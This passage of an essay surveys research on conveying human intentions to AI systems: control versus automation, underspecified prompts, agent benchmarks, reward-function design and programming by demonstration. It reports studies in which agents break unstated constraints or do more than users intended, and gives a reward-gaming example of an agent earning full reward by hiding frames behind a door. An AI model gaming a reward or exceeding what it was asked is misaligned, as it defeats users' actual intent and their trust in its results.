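| **High human control** | Piano, bicycle | Phone camera, lift |
| **Low human control** | Clock, mousetrap | Airbag, pacemaker |

He thinks complex, poorly understood tasks belong in the top right, with both high automation and high control. A phone camera sets the aperture and steadies the picture while its owner chooses what to photograph. If it focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the owner can tap the person's face, which would have saved the photographs of the debate. He doesn't think every system needs both. An airbag has to act before anyone could approve it, and people play the piano because they enjoy playing.

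His example of pain relief after surgery is more revealing. A simple drip delivers a fixed dose. A more automated machine could choose doses from sensor readings, but sensors can't measure how much pain a patient feels. A third design lets the patient squeeze a trigger for more medicine, but requires a wait of six to ten minutes between doses and limits the total. He prefers a design in which the patient squeezes the trigger and software chooses the dose.

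This division of work is sensible, since only the patient knows how much it hurts and the software may know better what is safe, but it doesn't avoid the trade-off. The patient has some control over the dose in the third design, while the software chooses it in the fourth. The patient may gain control over the pain, which is what they care about, but they lose some control over the medicine. In The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI*, Shneiderman explains to TechTalks that designers can automate some tasks heavily while leaving people in charge of "creative and personal preference tasks". On that reading, a whole product can be high on both measures, but someone still has to choose between the person and the machine for each decision.

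People can gain control over a result by giving up the steps only if they can specify the result they want. A resident can do this by setting a thermostat to 20 degrees, but no similar setting exists for a wall of photographs that looks right. Most of Shneiderman's examples are familiar machines such as lifts, dishwashers and ovens, whose users can choose from a few results by pressing a button. He admits that complex tasks in changing conditions still need research, and that nobody has objective measures of control and autonomy. Without those measures, it is hard to test whether a system is high on both.

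Supervising a machine can also leave people unable to take over from it. *Human control of AI systems* cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of a flight from Rio to Paris, in which the operators could not work out what had failed or fix it. Shneiderman lists fading skills and attention as unsolved problems. These problems matter less for a camera, whose owner checks every shot, than for an agent that works alone for hours.

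In 1997 Shneiderman put great weight on users feeling in control, but *Rethinking personhood and agency* notes that people can feel in control when they aren't, and can fail to feel it when they are. The feeling is still useful because, according to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, people who lose it while working with highly automated systems may become less involved and make less effort. So designers have a reason to preserve the feeling, but users shouldn't treat it as evidence that they will get the result they wanted.

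### Heer's shared workspace

In *Agency plus Automation* (2019), Jeffrey Heer, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, tried to show how a person and a program could divide individual decisions. He proposed "shared representations", meaning descriptions of the task that both the person and the software can work on. The software adds suggestions there, which the person can inspect or change before they take effect. Heer had built such systems for cleaning data, exploring data and translating text.

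*Agency + Automation*, a set of slides by Heer (2021), summarises the results from Wrangler, a data-cleaning tool. The user works directly on a table, and the software predicts what they are trying to do and previews possible changes. The user picks one, and it becomes a step that can run again on other data. Suggestions helped most with jobs people found hard, such as rearranging a table, while people did better with arbitrary formulas. Users liked suggestions that responded to something they had just done, but often ignored unprompted ones. This counts against Maes's hope that people would welcome software that takes the initiative, at least while they are busy with the task. Eric Horvitz's 1999 principles for deciding when a system should act address the same difficulty.

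Voyager, which suggests charts related to the one a user is viewing, led people to see over four times as many combinations of variables as existing tools did. This is useful for people who don't yet know what they are looking for, but seeing more charts doesn't necessarily help them understand the data. One user liked the suggestions but worried about starting to think less.

The translation experiments, from 2013 and 2014, compared different ways for professional translators to work. Correcting a complete machine translation was faster than translating by hand and gave better results. Working phrase by phrase, with suggestions that adapted to what the translator typed, was slightly slower than correcting but gave even better translations. Machine translation has improved so much since then that the results may be different now.

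Heer's systems show that people can keep the final say over every suggestion and still get a lot of help. It is less clear whether the result is still their own idea. In the phrase-by-phrase system, translators entered over 99% of characters through the software's aids, and some said machine translation made them less creative or put words in their heads. Heer says researchers need to measure more than quality and speed, including whether people stay in charge or passively accept what they see. Someone who approves each phrase controls the text in one sense, but may approve phrases they would never have written. A translator who cares about their own style might do better to draft each sentence before looking at the machine's version.

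## How much of an intention does a written goal carry?

A written goal carries the parts of an intention that the user thought of and managed to put into words. The system supplies the rest, and the user may not be able to tell which parts of the result they asked for.

### How a system fills in a request

Suppose a householder asks an agent to hang twelve photographs so that they look right. The householder doesn't specify the spacing because they trust the agent to choose it, and doesn't mention their grandmother's portrait because they didn't think of it. The agent can't tell from the request which omission was deliberate.

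The agent first looks to its surroundings for the missing details. The size of the wall and the position of the light switch rule out some layouts. For everything else it does what was usual in its training, so it might centre the group at eye level with the largest picture in the middle. If the grandmother's portrait is the smallest, it may end up in a corner. The agent then reports that the photographs are up. The householder sees a tidy wall and may never learn that the agent arranged the pictures by size.

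In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models fill such gaps correctly. They collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products, left some out of each prompt, and checked whether the answers met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for formatting requirements, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. A rule about one portrait is more like these circumstantial requirements than the formatting ones.

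These guesses can also change without notice, so users may lose a default they like when a system is updated. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in 2024, it was 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it.

Some omissions matter much more than others. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long tasks with details removed. It calls an omission benign if agents work out the missing detail, divergent if the results vary, and outcome-critical if agents consistently fail. In the picture-hanging example, leaving out the type of hook is probably benign and leaving out the order of the pictures is probably divergent, while leaving out the fact about the grandmother could be outcome-critical. The householder would need to know the agent's habits to predict which kind each omission is.

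Richter and Papadakis (2026) found in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that running the same coding request several times often doesn't reveal that it is unclear, because a model can misread it the same way each time. In one task, the model had to find the maximum value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number of any kind every time, but the task's author had wanted the largest whole number. Across a set of beginners' programming problems, models settled on a single wrong reading about 10% of the time, and this rose to over 50% when the descriptions were deliberately underspecified. Five identical layouts for the wall would therefore not show that the agent had understood the request.

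Users can inspect the result instead, but they have to know what to look for. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) examined 180 pieces of AI-written code and found an average of 3.8 unstated assumptions in each.

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) examines who decides what when people talk with chatbots. In 638 real conversations, people did most of the goal-setting, but the chatbots' share grew as the goals became more specific. In simulations where AI models played the users, making the users vaguer raised the assistant's share of the requirements from 31% to 70%. The researchers also showed ten people an analysis of a trip they had planned with a chatbot, and nine noticed something they had been unaware of. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Many users would accept losing some control in this way if they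 didn't dislike the result.

### Agents with a goal, a fact or a rule missing

The consequences depend on what is missing from the instructions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 computer tasks, such as transcribing audio or setting who can open a folder. Each task had one complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints were vague or missing. Each model ran in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), for a total of 20,160 runs.

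| What was wrong with the instructions | Finished the intended task | Obeyed the intended constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Vague goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Vague context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Vague constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

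The agents usually failed to do the task when the goal was missing, which a user would probably notice. When the constraints were missing, they completed the task as often as usual but broke those constraints, so the work could look fine.

The zero in the last row shows how little an agent can know about a prohibition nobody has mentioned, rather than how careless agents are. The researchers gave the agents tools that broke the intended rules, removed the rules from the instructions, and then scored the agents on whether they followed those rules. A careful person would have broken some of them too. The figures for missing goals also somewhat understate the agents' ability, because an agent that stopped to ask a question got no answer and so couldn't finish.

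*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tried a fairer version in which agents could discover the unstated requirements by looking around. For example, someone who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space presumably wants to keep active projects and files with no backup. The best of 16 models met every requirement in 48.3% of 205 simulated situations. The researchers kept only situations that at least one leading model had failed, so this result doesn't show how often agents fail ordinary requests, and newer models may do better. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when agents maintained computer systems. Given harmless but incomplete instructions, agents acted on the wrong target or did more than the user intended.

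### The gulf of envisioning

Users could avoid many of these problems by writing more, but writing more is harder than it sounds. Subramonyam and colleagues divide their "gulf of envisioning" into three gaps and illustrate them with someone who asks a language model to "Write a toast for Taylor".

People face the capability gap when they don't know what the task should be. Someone writing the toast themselves decides as they go whether to mention golf or how long to speak, but someone delegating it has to decide in advance, without the reminders that come from doing the work. Even people who often make peanut butter sandwiches tend to leave out steps when they explain how.

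The instruction gap is not knowing how to tell the system what to do. A user with the same wish might write "Make it funny" or "act as Taylor's best friend" and get quite different toasts. Subramonyam and colleagues wrote about 2024 models, which could respond very differently to small changes in wording. Better models have probably narrowed this gap more than the others.

The intentionality gap is not knowing what to expect from the output. Someone who asks for a toast in five words gets back fluent text and has to judge it without having thought about what it should contain. They may not know whether it could be better, or how. This differs from the gulf of evaluation, where the system displays its results badly. The toast is easy to read, but the user has nothing to compare it with.

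People also tend to fixate on the first solution they see. A householder shown a neat grid might ask the agent to lower it slightly and never consider a single long row. Subramonyam and colleagues expect this to be worst for people who started with the least developed intentions, which makes sense because they have the least reason to reject what they are shown.

A short request makes sense when any adequate result will do. For example, a user who would be happy with any decent toast would waste time planning it in detail. A longer request is worth writing when the user would care whether the result is good or only adequate.

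### Briefing a colleague and briefing an AI

Experienced users write more for an AI than for a person. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals at their own institution to choose a project that would take months, such as designing a gesture-controlled musical instrument or planning a home renovation. Each person wrote one brief for a human colleague and one for an AI, in varying order, with 20 minutes for each. The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for the colleague.

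The briefs for colleagues mostly explained what the project was for and let them decide how to do it. The briefs for the AI listed the documents to produce, named the sources to use, and often told the AI when to stop and check in. One participant worried that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would realise that the project needed something simple. Another told the AI to explore as widely as it liked, which nobody thought a human needed to be told.

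So the extra words mostly covered things that participants trusted a colleague to work out. They said they wanted an AI that would question the goal before starting, so they could leave some of these things out.

Nobody ran the briefs, so the study shows what these users believed about AI, not whether the longer briefs conveyed more. There is some reason to doubt that they did, since Yang and colleagues found that models followed stated requirements less reliably as the list grew, with performance falling by up to 19%. Current models can probably handle a longer list, but a better model can't fix a brief whose author forgot something. All 16 participants felt that their briefs were complete, and a householder could feel the same after writing 346 words about spacing, height and hooks without mentioning the grandmother.

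### Goals in logic and numbers

People who need more precision than English offers can write goals in a formal language, where every statement has exactly one meaning. This guarantees that the machine interprets the statement correctly, but the statement may still not describe what the person wants.

Linear temporal logic is a small language for saying what must happen over time, with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Engineers use it to check software and plan robots' movements. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began studying how people misread it after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing it at a research talk and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), they tested students on a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used the logic before. When translating English into formulas, as people must do to set goals for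 machines in this logic, two groups of students got 47% wrong and the researchers got 28% wrong. Translating formulas into English was easier: the students got 23% and 24% wrong, and the researchers 15%.

The most common mistake was leaving out "always". Suppose a panel has a red light and a blue light, and the blue one must be on whenever the red one is. The correct formula is:

always(Red → Blue)

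Without "always", the formula Red → Blue applies only to the first moment. If the red light is off at that moment, the panel satisfies the formula whatever the lights do afterwards. People are likely to miss this because the English "if red is on, blue is on" sounds like a permanent rule.

Some mistakes came from ambiguous English instead. For "Blue will turn on", the researchers wanted a formula that was true if the blue light was on now or later. Some students required the light to be off first and then come on, which Greenman and colleagues accept as a reasonable reading. Students had to choose one of the two meanings to write a formula, but they couldn't learn from the logic which one was intended. The error rates might be lower in practice, since the researchers asked students not to use software to check what their formulas meant.

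Reward functions have a different weakness. A reward function gives a number to each situation, and a learning program looks for the behaviour that earns the highest total. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training in the field to write one for a simulated creature that should stay fed for as many steps as possible. The creature lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it can't eat while it is thirsty. The participants assigned a number to each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

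One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Fed** | −0.35 | 1 |

The highest total comes from standing at the water and drinking forever, even though each value looks sensible. Being fed and not thirsty scores best, and being hungry and thirsty scores worst. When food and water are far apart, the walk between them can take nine steps, and thirst returns after about ten steps on average. A creature that reaches the food earns about ten points from eating and then loses about nine walking back thirsty, and it may get thirsty before it reaches the food. If it never leaves the water, it collects 0.3 points on most steps.

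Of the participants, 53% submitted a reward function that failed to express the task in at least some layouts. According to Booth and colleagues, the main cause was that people rated each situation separately and forgot that the program would add up the ratings. Many also fitted their numbers to the learning method they were using. Of the 22 people whose work allowed the comparison, 15 had discarded a reward function that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard learning method. With one such method, a participant's discarded version scored 138,092 and the submitted version scored 1,031.

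The study used a single toy problem, and some of the participants were undergraduates. The result is still striking because the goal was so easy to state. One point for every step on which the creature was fed would have been enough, but 97% of the participants added other rewards, usually to help it learn faster. If people can misstate a goal this simple, they should be very careful about putting numbers on "looks right". For example, an agent rewarded for every level frame could earn the full reward by hanging all twelve in a column behind the door.

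### What words do well

Words are the best way to convey many parts of an intention, though, because they can name a familiar kind of thing. A user who wants picture frames of different sizes hung close together can ask for a "salon hang", which is much quicker than drawing the arrangement. This works as long as the user and the system understand the name in the same way.

A written goal can also include conditions that anyone can measure. For example, "Keep every frame at least 120 centimetres from the floor" protects the pictures from a toddler, and the householder can check it with a tape measure.

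Written instructions may be most useful for stating prohibitions. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, agents obeyed the constraints in 98.7% of runs when the instructions stated them and in 4.7% when they didn't. "Don't put Grandma in the bottom row" takes a few seconds to write and would probably have saved the portrait. An example can't easily convey a prohibition, because a wall with no portrait in the bottom row doesn't show that the row was kept clear of portraits on purpose. Huang and colleagues advise users to state first what the agent may do and which data it may use, then the result they want, and then the information it needs.

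Finally, a sentence can cover a case that hasn't come up yet. "If a frame is cracked, leave it out and tell me" applies even if all twelve frames are intact when the householder writes it. Yang and colleagues found that models were especially bad at guessing this kind of conditional requirement, so it is one of the most useful to state.

### Do better models close the gap?

Better models can infer some of what a written goal leaves out. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model o3-mini guessed 44.7% of unstated requirements, more than a smaller model did. A more capable agent can also search more of its surroundings for clues. If it could read a family's messages, it might find an old argument about where the grandmother's portrait should hang, though the householder may not want it to read them.

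A model that is good at a task isn't always good at guessing what the user left out. In *AM-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the top two of the five models when the instructions were complete, but ranked fourth and fifth on average when details were missing.

However skilled an agent is, if a fact appears neither in the request nor anywhere the agent can look, it can only guess what most people would want. Suppose 90 out of 100 householders want the largest picture in the middle. An agent that always puts it there will please those 90 and disappoint the other ten every time. Those ten may also be less likely to check, because the agent is usually right about everything else. Better guessing therefore helps people with common wishes most, and people with unusual wishes still have to state them.

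### Does AI change what people intend?

All of this assumes that the user has an intention and that the only question is how much of it the written goal conveys. Sarkar (2024) disputes this in *Intention Is All You Need*, arguing that generative AI also supplies intentions and pushes different people towards similar ones, an effect he calls "mechanised convergence".

He cites several experiments. In one with 293 people, those who saw even a single AI-generated idea wrote short stories that were more alike. In another, with 758 management consultants, most of those given ChatGPT kept around 90% of its text, and their ideas varied less than those of consultants working without it. In a third, 1,506 people wrote with a language model that favoured one side of an issue, and a later survey found that their own opinions had shifted.

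Sarkar also doubts that people usually have a finished intention to hand over. They often form one by working with a material that resists them, as a carpenter adapts a design to the grain of the wood. If a system removes all the resistance, people may lose the chance to find out what they want.

The evidence for convergence is good, but it doesn't always show that anyone's intention changed. If a hundred householders have no opinion about the gap between frames and all accept six centimetres, their walls become more alike without anyone giving up a preference. The third experiment is harder to explain this way, because people's opinions changed as well as their text.

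People also influence each other's goals, sometimes more strongly than chatbots do. When Kim and colleagues had pairs of people plan trips together, one partner's share of the goal-setting ranged from 7% to 100%. With a chatbot, the range was 36% to 92%. The study included only a handful of pairs, and the chatbots' influence was more often indirect, which may make it harder to notice. A popular model could also nudge millions of people in the same direction, far more than a friend with strong views could.

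Designers may be able to return some decisions to users. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a tool that asks programmers about design choices, keeps their answers in an editable list, and turns each answer into tests of the agent's code. In a study with 14 programmers, the tool helped them and the agent stay in agreement about the design. Its questions alert users to decisions they didn't know existed, but the options on offer may still shape what users choose. Sarkar prefers AI that criticises and provokes people instead of just assisting them.

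He concedes that convergence is a tendency across many people, and that each of them may feel the system is merely carrying out their wishes. The householder therefore can't tell from one wall whether the agent has changed their taste. The effect would be visible only if the walls of many homes began to look the same.

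## What can a demonstration convey that a description cannot?

A demonstration can convey details that a person never thought to mention, because the work includes them anyway. Someone who arranges family pictures in a hallway shows the system how wide the gaps are and which cousins' pictures are kept apart. But the system sees everything the person did and has to infer which parts mattered.

Programming by demonstration aims to let people automate dull work without learning to write code. The user performs a task, and the software infers a program that can do it again in new situations. A macro recorder, the simplest tool of this kind, only stores keystrokes or clicks and repeats them. *Eager* (Cypher, 1991) gives the example of someone who selects "William" in "Dear William" and then "Mrs. Julie Kincaid" in "Dear Mrs. Julie Kincaid". A macro recorder can't then select "Ms. Atkins" in the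 next letter, because it can't form the rule "all the words after Dear".

### Eager's green highlights

Eager was an Apple research program that continuously monitored people's actions in HyperCard, software for making stacks of linked cards, to find repetition. If someone copied a line of text from card 2 and later copied one from card 3, Eager treated this as the start of a loop's second round and compared each new action with its counterpart in the first round. It could recognise counting numbers, days of the week, roman numerals and evenly spaced screen positions. If every pair of actions fitted a pattern, an icon appeared, and Eager highlighted in green the item it predicted the user would click next.

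Users could therefore check Eager's guess without reading a rule. If the green item kept matching what they were about to choose, they could click the icon and let Eager finish the job. If it didn't, they carried on working and Eager revised its program.

Seven people tried Eager without any explanation. They did 17 of their 21 tasks correctly by hand, and Eager found the pattern in all 17, even when people changed their method halfway through. Yet all seven felt uncomfortable when it took over. Cypher then changed Eager to save a copy of the user's work before taking over, and added a mode in which it paused for approval before each step.

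The unease was reasonable because the highlights showed what Eager would do next but not when it would stop. Cypher imagines a user who wants to delete the documents in one folder, but the program goes on to delete every document on the disk. Three of the seven users also clicked the icon as soon as it appeared, without waiting to see whether the green guesses were right.

### How a second example removes rival rules

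Suppose the householder has a list of captions and wants to keep only the names. They change "Ann Lee, 1961" to "Ann Lee". At least four rules would explain this edit but give different results further down the list.

| Rule | Ann Lee, 1961 | Mary Jo Smith, 1974 | Tom Reed, c. 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first seven characters | Ann Lee | Mary Jo | Tom Ree |
| Keep the first two words | Ann Lee | Mary Jo | Tom Reed |
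| Delete the last six characters | Ann Lee | Mary Jo Smith | Tom Reed, c |
| Keep everything before the comma | Ann Lee | Mary Jo Smith | Tom Reed |

If the householder now changes the second caption to "Mary Jo Smith", the top two rules no longer fit. The other two still fit, and they give the same result for any caption that ends in a comma, a space and a four-digit year. It takes a caption without that ending, such as Tom Reed's, to tell them apart.

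Computer scientists call the set of programs consistent with the examples so far a version space. If H is every program the system can represent, and each example consists of a starting text i and the result o that the user produced, then:

version space = {h in H : h(i) = o for every example}

Each new example can only shrink the set of programs that fit the examples. SMARTedit, a text editor from the University of Washington, worked this way. *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, 2001) explains that the editor built its large set of programs from smaller sets of simple actions, such as moving the cursor or deleting text, so it didn't have to list every program separately.

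In *Learning Repetitive Text-editing Procedures with SMARTedit*, Lau, Wolfman and colleagues describe a user deleting the programmers' comments from a web page's code. The user removes the first comment by pressing the delete key fifteen times. They might want to delete exactly fifteen characters each time, but more likely they want to delete everything up to the mark that closes the comment. After this one demonstration, SMARTedit correctly guesses where the next comment begins and how much to delete, assigning these guesses probabilities of 40% and 27%. After the user accepts both, the probability for the third comment rises to 100%.

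SMARTedit gets that figure by adding up the probabilities of all the remaining programs that would produce the same result. So 100% means that they all produce the same result on the third comment, but they may still produce different results on the fortieth.

Lau and colleagues tested SMARTedit on 30 editing tasks. It needed only one or two demonstrations for 18 of them, though one of the system's designers gave the demonstrations. In a task that involved reformatting an array of numbers, two rules gave the same answers for the first eighteen cases but different answers for the nineteenth, where SMARTedit chose the wrong one. Three demonstrations would have been enough if that irregular case had come early. So the choice of examples can matter more than the number, but a user who hasn't read the whole list doesn't know which case is irregular.

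Demonstrating also takes time. Six computer science students who were new to SMARTedit saved time only when a task had more than about 15 repetitions. On one task, two of SMARTedit's designers saved time after five.

### Flash Fill

People often explain a task with examples without being asked to. In *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples*, Gulwani, Harris and Singh (2012) looked at online forums where spreadsheet users asked experts for help. Most requests contained only examples of inputs and the outputs users wanted. These examples often left the task unclear, so the user and the expert might exchange messages for days.

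With Flash Fill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013, the user types the result they want beside a cell or two, and the software fills in the rest of the column. It compares only the text before and after, whereas SMARTedit also follows the user's editing steps in between.

Suppose the user turns (425)-706-7709 into 425-706-7709. One program would copy the area code and then copy "-706-7709" in one piece. Another would copy the three groups of digits and insert the hyphens between them. Only the second program can handle 510.220.5586, which has no hyphens to copy. The method finds the programs that fit each example, keeps those that fit all the similar examples, and tries the simplest and most general ones first.

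A system that learns from demonstrations can also learn conditions, if the user shows both cases. For example, in a column of phone numbers, 235 7654 should become 425-235-7654 because local numbers need a default area code. The system can't infer this rule from the complete numbers, so the user has to fill in at least one short number by hand.

Gulwani and colleagues' prototypes could also run the remaining programs on the rest of the column and highlight the cells for which the programs gave different results. In the list of captions, this would highlight Tom Reed. Highlighting saves the user from checking a thousand rows, but it can't flag a cell for which every remaining program gives the same wrong answer.

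### Why earlier systems failed with users

Programming by demonstration had not caught on widely by 2008, although Lieberman mentions several systems that reached a large group of users in Japan. *Why PBD Systems Fail* (Lau, 2008), an IBM report that *AI Magazine* published in 2009, argues that accurate guessing isn't enough and that poor usability was a critical barrier. Lau had worked on SMARTedit, on Sheepdog, which learned computer repairs by recording experts, and on CoScripter, which recorded tasks on websites as plain-text scripts.

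These systems handled failure badly. A mistake during a SMARTedit demonstration could leave the version space empty, meaning that no program fit all the examples, and the user had to start again. In CoScripter, one wrong step could make the rest of a script go wrong while the software still reported success, and few users watched closely enough to notice.

Users who did see a mistake often couldn't fix it. They wanted to change a rule such as "set the font size to 12" directly, but SMARTedit and Sheepdog needed another demonstration. They also struggled to understand what the software had learned. SMARTedit's instruction for making text bold was "set the CharWeight to 1", and users could find out what a Sheepdog procedure would do only by running it. System administrators feared that a procedure they sent to a client might wipe the client's hard disk. Lau points out that 99% accuracy does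 little to reassure users if the remaining 1% can be destructive.

People also wanted to automate part of a task and do the rest their own way. Early versions of Sheepdog assumed that everything the user did belonged to the task, so an instant message that popped up midway could disrupt them. Automation often wasn't worth the trouble. SMARTedit was a separate editor, and users felt they could finish a quick edit by hand sooner than they could switch to it. Some CoScripter users spent longer looking for the right script than the task would have taken.

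Lau drew these reasons from user studies and informal feedback, without measuring how many people each problem put off. Flash Fill's later success nevertheless supports her. It is part of a program that people already have open, it shows its results at once, and it takes seconds to try. Gulwani (2017) puts its users in the hundreds of millions, though that figure may count everyone who uses Excel. But Mayer, Soares and colleagues still describe users' lack of confidence in the inferred program as a key obstacle.

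### Packing a box by example, in words and in logic

To measure how much more a demonstration conveys than a description, researchers need to know what the person was trying to convey. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025) therefore chose the patterns for participants to convey. They asked 35 people to arrange red, green and blue rectangles in and around a box on a screen. Each participant first saw eight finished arrangements that followed 12 patterns, such as "green objects are east of red objects", but wasn't told what the patterns were. Participants then made eight arrangements of their own, trying to follow every pattern they had noticed. Afterward, they described the patterns in their own words and then, after an introduction to a formal language for such patterns, wrote them in that language.

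The table gives the average share of participants whose demonstrations, words or formulas contained each type of rule. There were three rules of each type.

| Type of rule | Demonstrations | Own words | Formal language |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour is north or east of another | 100% | 94% | 83% |
| Each object touches another of its colour | 100% | 83% | 20% |
| Each object fits into a corner formed by walls or other objects | 90% | 63% | 7% |
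| Objects of one colour stay inside the box | 80% | 3% | 2% |
| All 12 rules | 92% | 61% | 28% |

To infer the rules from each person's demonstrations, the software searched about 49,000 possible rules and kept those that all eight arrangements obeyed. Some of these would fit only by chance, so it scattered the objects at random 100 times to estimate the probability that an object would meet each rule. It then raised that probability to the power of the number of relevant objects across all the demonstrations, and kept the rule only if the result was below 5%.

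Suppose the rule is that oranges lie west of apples, and a randomly placed orange has a 0.3 probability of meeting it. If a demonstration contains two oranges, the chance that both meet the rule by accident is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%, which is too high for the software to keep the rule. A second such demonstration lowers the chance to 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081, or less than 1%, and the software keeps the rule.

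This calculation treats the objects as independent, which Cuellar and colleagues concede may not be realistic. If the rule were that the two oranges touch each other, either both would meet it or neither would. The chance for one demonstration would then be 0.3 instead of 0.09, and it would take three demonstrations to bring it below 5%.

The method still satisfied the participants. For each person, the software built one arrangement from the inferred rules and another from the formulas the person had written. Participants generally agreed that the first matched their demonstrations and disagreed that the second did. To check whether using random scattering as the comparison affected the ratings, the researchers replaced it for 15 participants with arrangements that the other 20 had made before seeing any patterns. This made no detectable difference.

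Demonstrations had the largest advantage on the rule that objects go inside the box, which almost nobody wrote down, presumably because it seemed too obvious to mention. A current language model would probably guess this rule, so this part of the gap may matter little in practice. Excluding those three rules, demonstrations recovered 97% of the patterns and people's own words recovered 80%.

The demonstrations also showed what vague words meant. Several people wrote that objects "clustered" around a corner. Some of them always placed the objects against the walls, while others only put them nearby. A system given only the word would have to guess which arrangement the person meant, as it would if the householder asked for the pictures on the left to be "a little looser".

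The study doesn't show that demonstrations convey people's own wishes this well. The participants were copying patterns they had been shown, and a person can copy a pattern without noticing it. That person would get credit for the demonstration but not for the description. With a real wall, this would be an advantage of demonstrating, because the householder might care about a feature they had never noticed. But the participants had no reason to care whether blue objects touched.

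The comparison with language was also uneven. Participants gave eight demonstrations but only one description, and they had just met the formal language, so the 28% reflects how beginners use it. No system acted on their plain-English descriptions. The researchers judged which rules each description contained, which they admit is subjective. The shares also count only the intended rules that the software recovered, so adding unintended rules wouldn't lower them. With 49,000 candidates, some unintended ones could easily pass the 5% test by chance.

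### Showing a language model how to do it

Language models can often interpret a demonstration better than earlier systems because they already know a lot about what people do on websites. *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension that records a user's clicks and typing. Language models then infer the steps, which appear as a diagram of linked boxes, each containing written instructions for an agent. Users can rearrange the boxes, rewrite the instructions, or adapt the whole workflow to a similar task with a sentence, such as asking for a trip to Paris instead of Tokyo.

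Twelve people aged 20 to 24 each did three tasks. They demonstrated one task, built the diagram by hand for another, and wrote a prompt for a single agent for the third. The table shows how many were satisfied with the first result.

| Task | Demonstration | Diagram built by hand | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting about a trip on social media | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Planning a weekend away | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
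| Gathering news about visa rules | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Total | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

These counts don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that demonstration captured users' intentions better than both alternatives. Demonstration beat prompting by two people in twelve, entirely because of the easiest task, and building the diagram by hand did slightly better than either. The prompt also went to a single agent, while the other methods divided the work into steps, so dividing the work may have helped as much as demonstrating it.

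There is stronger evidence that people find demonstrating pleasant. On the two harder tasks, they rated the overall experience 6.1 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for prompting, and reported about half the cognitive demand. Some began without a complete plan and worked out what they wanted as they went. One said doing the task yourself involves "some personal value judgment", which the AI can then imitate.

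Participants also combined the two ways of instructing the system. Everyone who had demonstrated a task could use words to adapt the workflow to a similar task within two attempts. Others corrected the software's guesses by hand, including one user who changed two steps to run at the same time instead of in sequence. But only two of the twelve participants noticed that the diagram was changing while they worked, so most weren't checking the software's interpretation as it developed.

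### What a demonstration leaves out

A demonstration includes details forced by the setting, such as the two rows the householder used because the hallway's ceiling was low. Arranging a second wall under a higher ceiling would show the system that two rows weren't a preference, but the householder would have to realise that the hallway left this unclear. People who just want to get the work done will naturally demonstrate on whatever comes next, and picking more informative examples takes some practice.

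The demonstrator also has to be able to do the task. Someone who is bad at arranging pictures will teach the system to hang them badly, even if they would recognise a better arrangement when they saw it. They might do better to choose between finished layouts or draw the one they want. Researchers can analyse such choices with the same mathematics as demonstrations, and people can already use drawings to show some robots what they want.

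A demonstration also leaves out cases that never came up. If none of the hallway frames was cracked, the system has no example of what to do with a cracked one. Eager couldn't learn that an action depended on a condition, and ALLOY can't either. Flash Fill's method can, but only if the user gives it an example of each case.

Actions also rarely reveal the reasons for them. The householder may keep the photographs away from the hallway window to prevent fading or to avoid reflections on the glass. In a living room whose window never gets direct sun, a householder worried about fading could hang them opposite the window, but one who dislikes reflections still wouldn't want them there. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ALLOY mainly captures how people do things rather than why.

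Cuellar and colleagues' 5% test gives an idea of how hard it is to demonstrate a prohibition. In three rows of four pictures, two of the twelve places are bottom corners, so a random arrangement keeps the grandmother's portrait out of them 83% of the time. The householder would have to arrange 17 walls before the chance of avoiding those corners on every wall by accident fell below 5%. Two walls would be enough to show that the portrait belongs in the top left corner, because a random arrangement puts it there only one time in twelve. Demonstrations are good at conveying choices that would rarely happen by accident, but a prohibition usually rules out so little that most arrangements satisfy it anyway.

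### Recorded workflows in 2026

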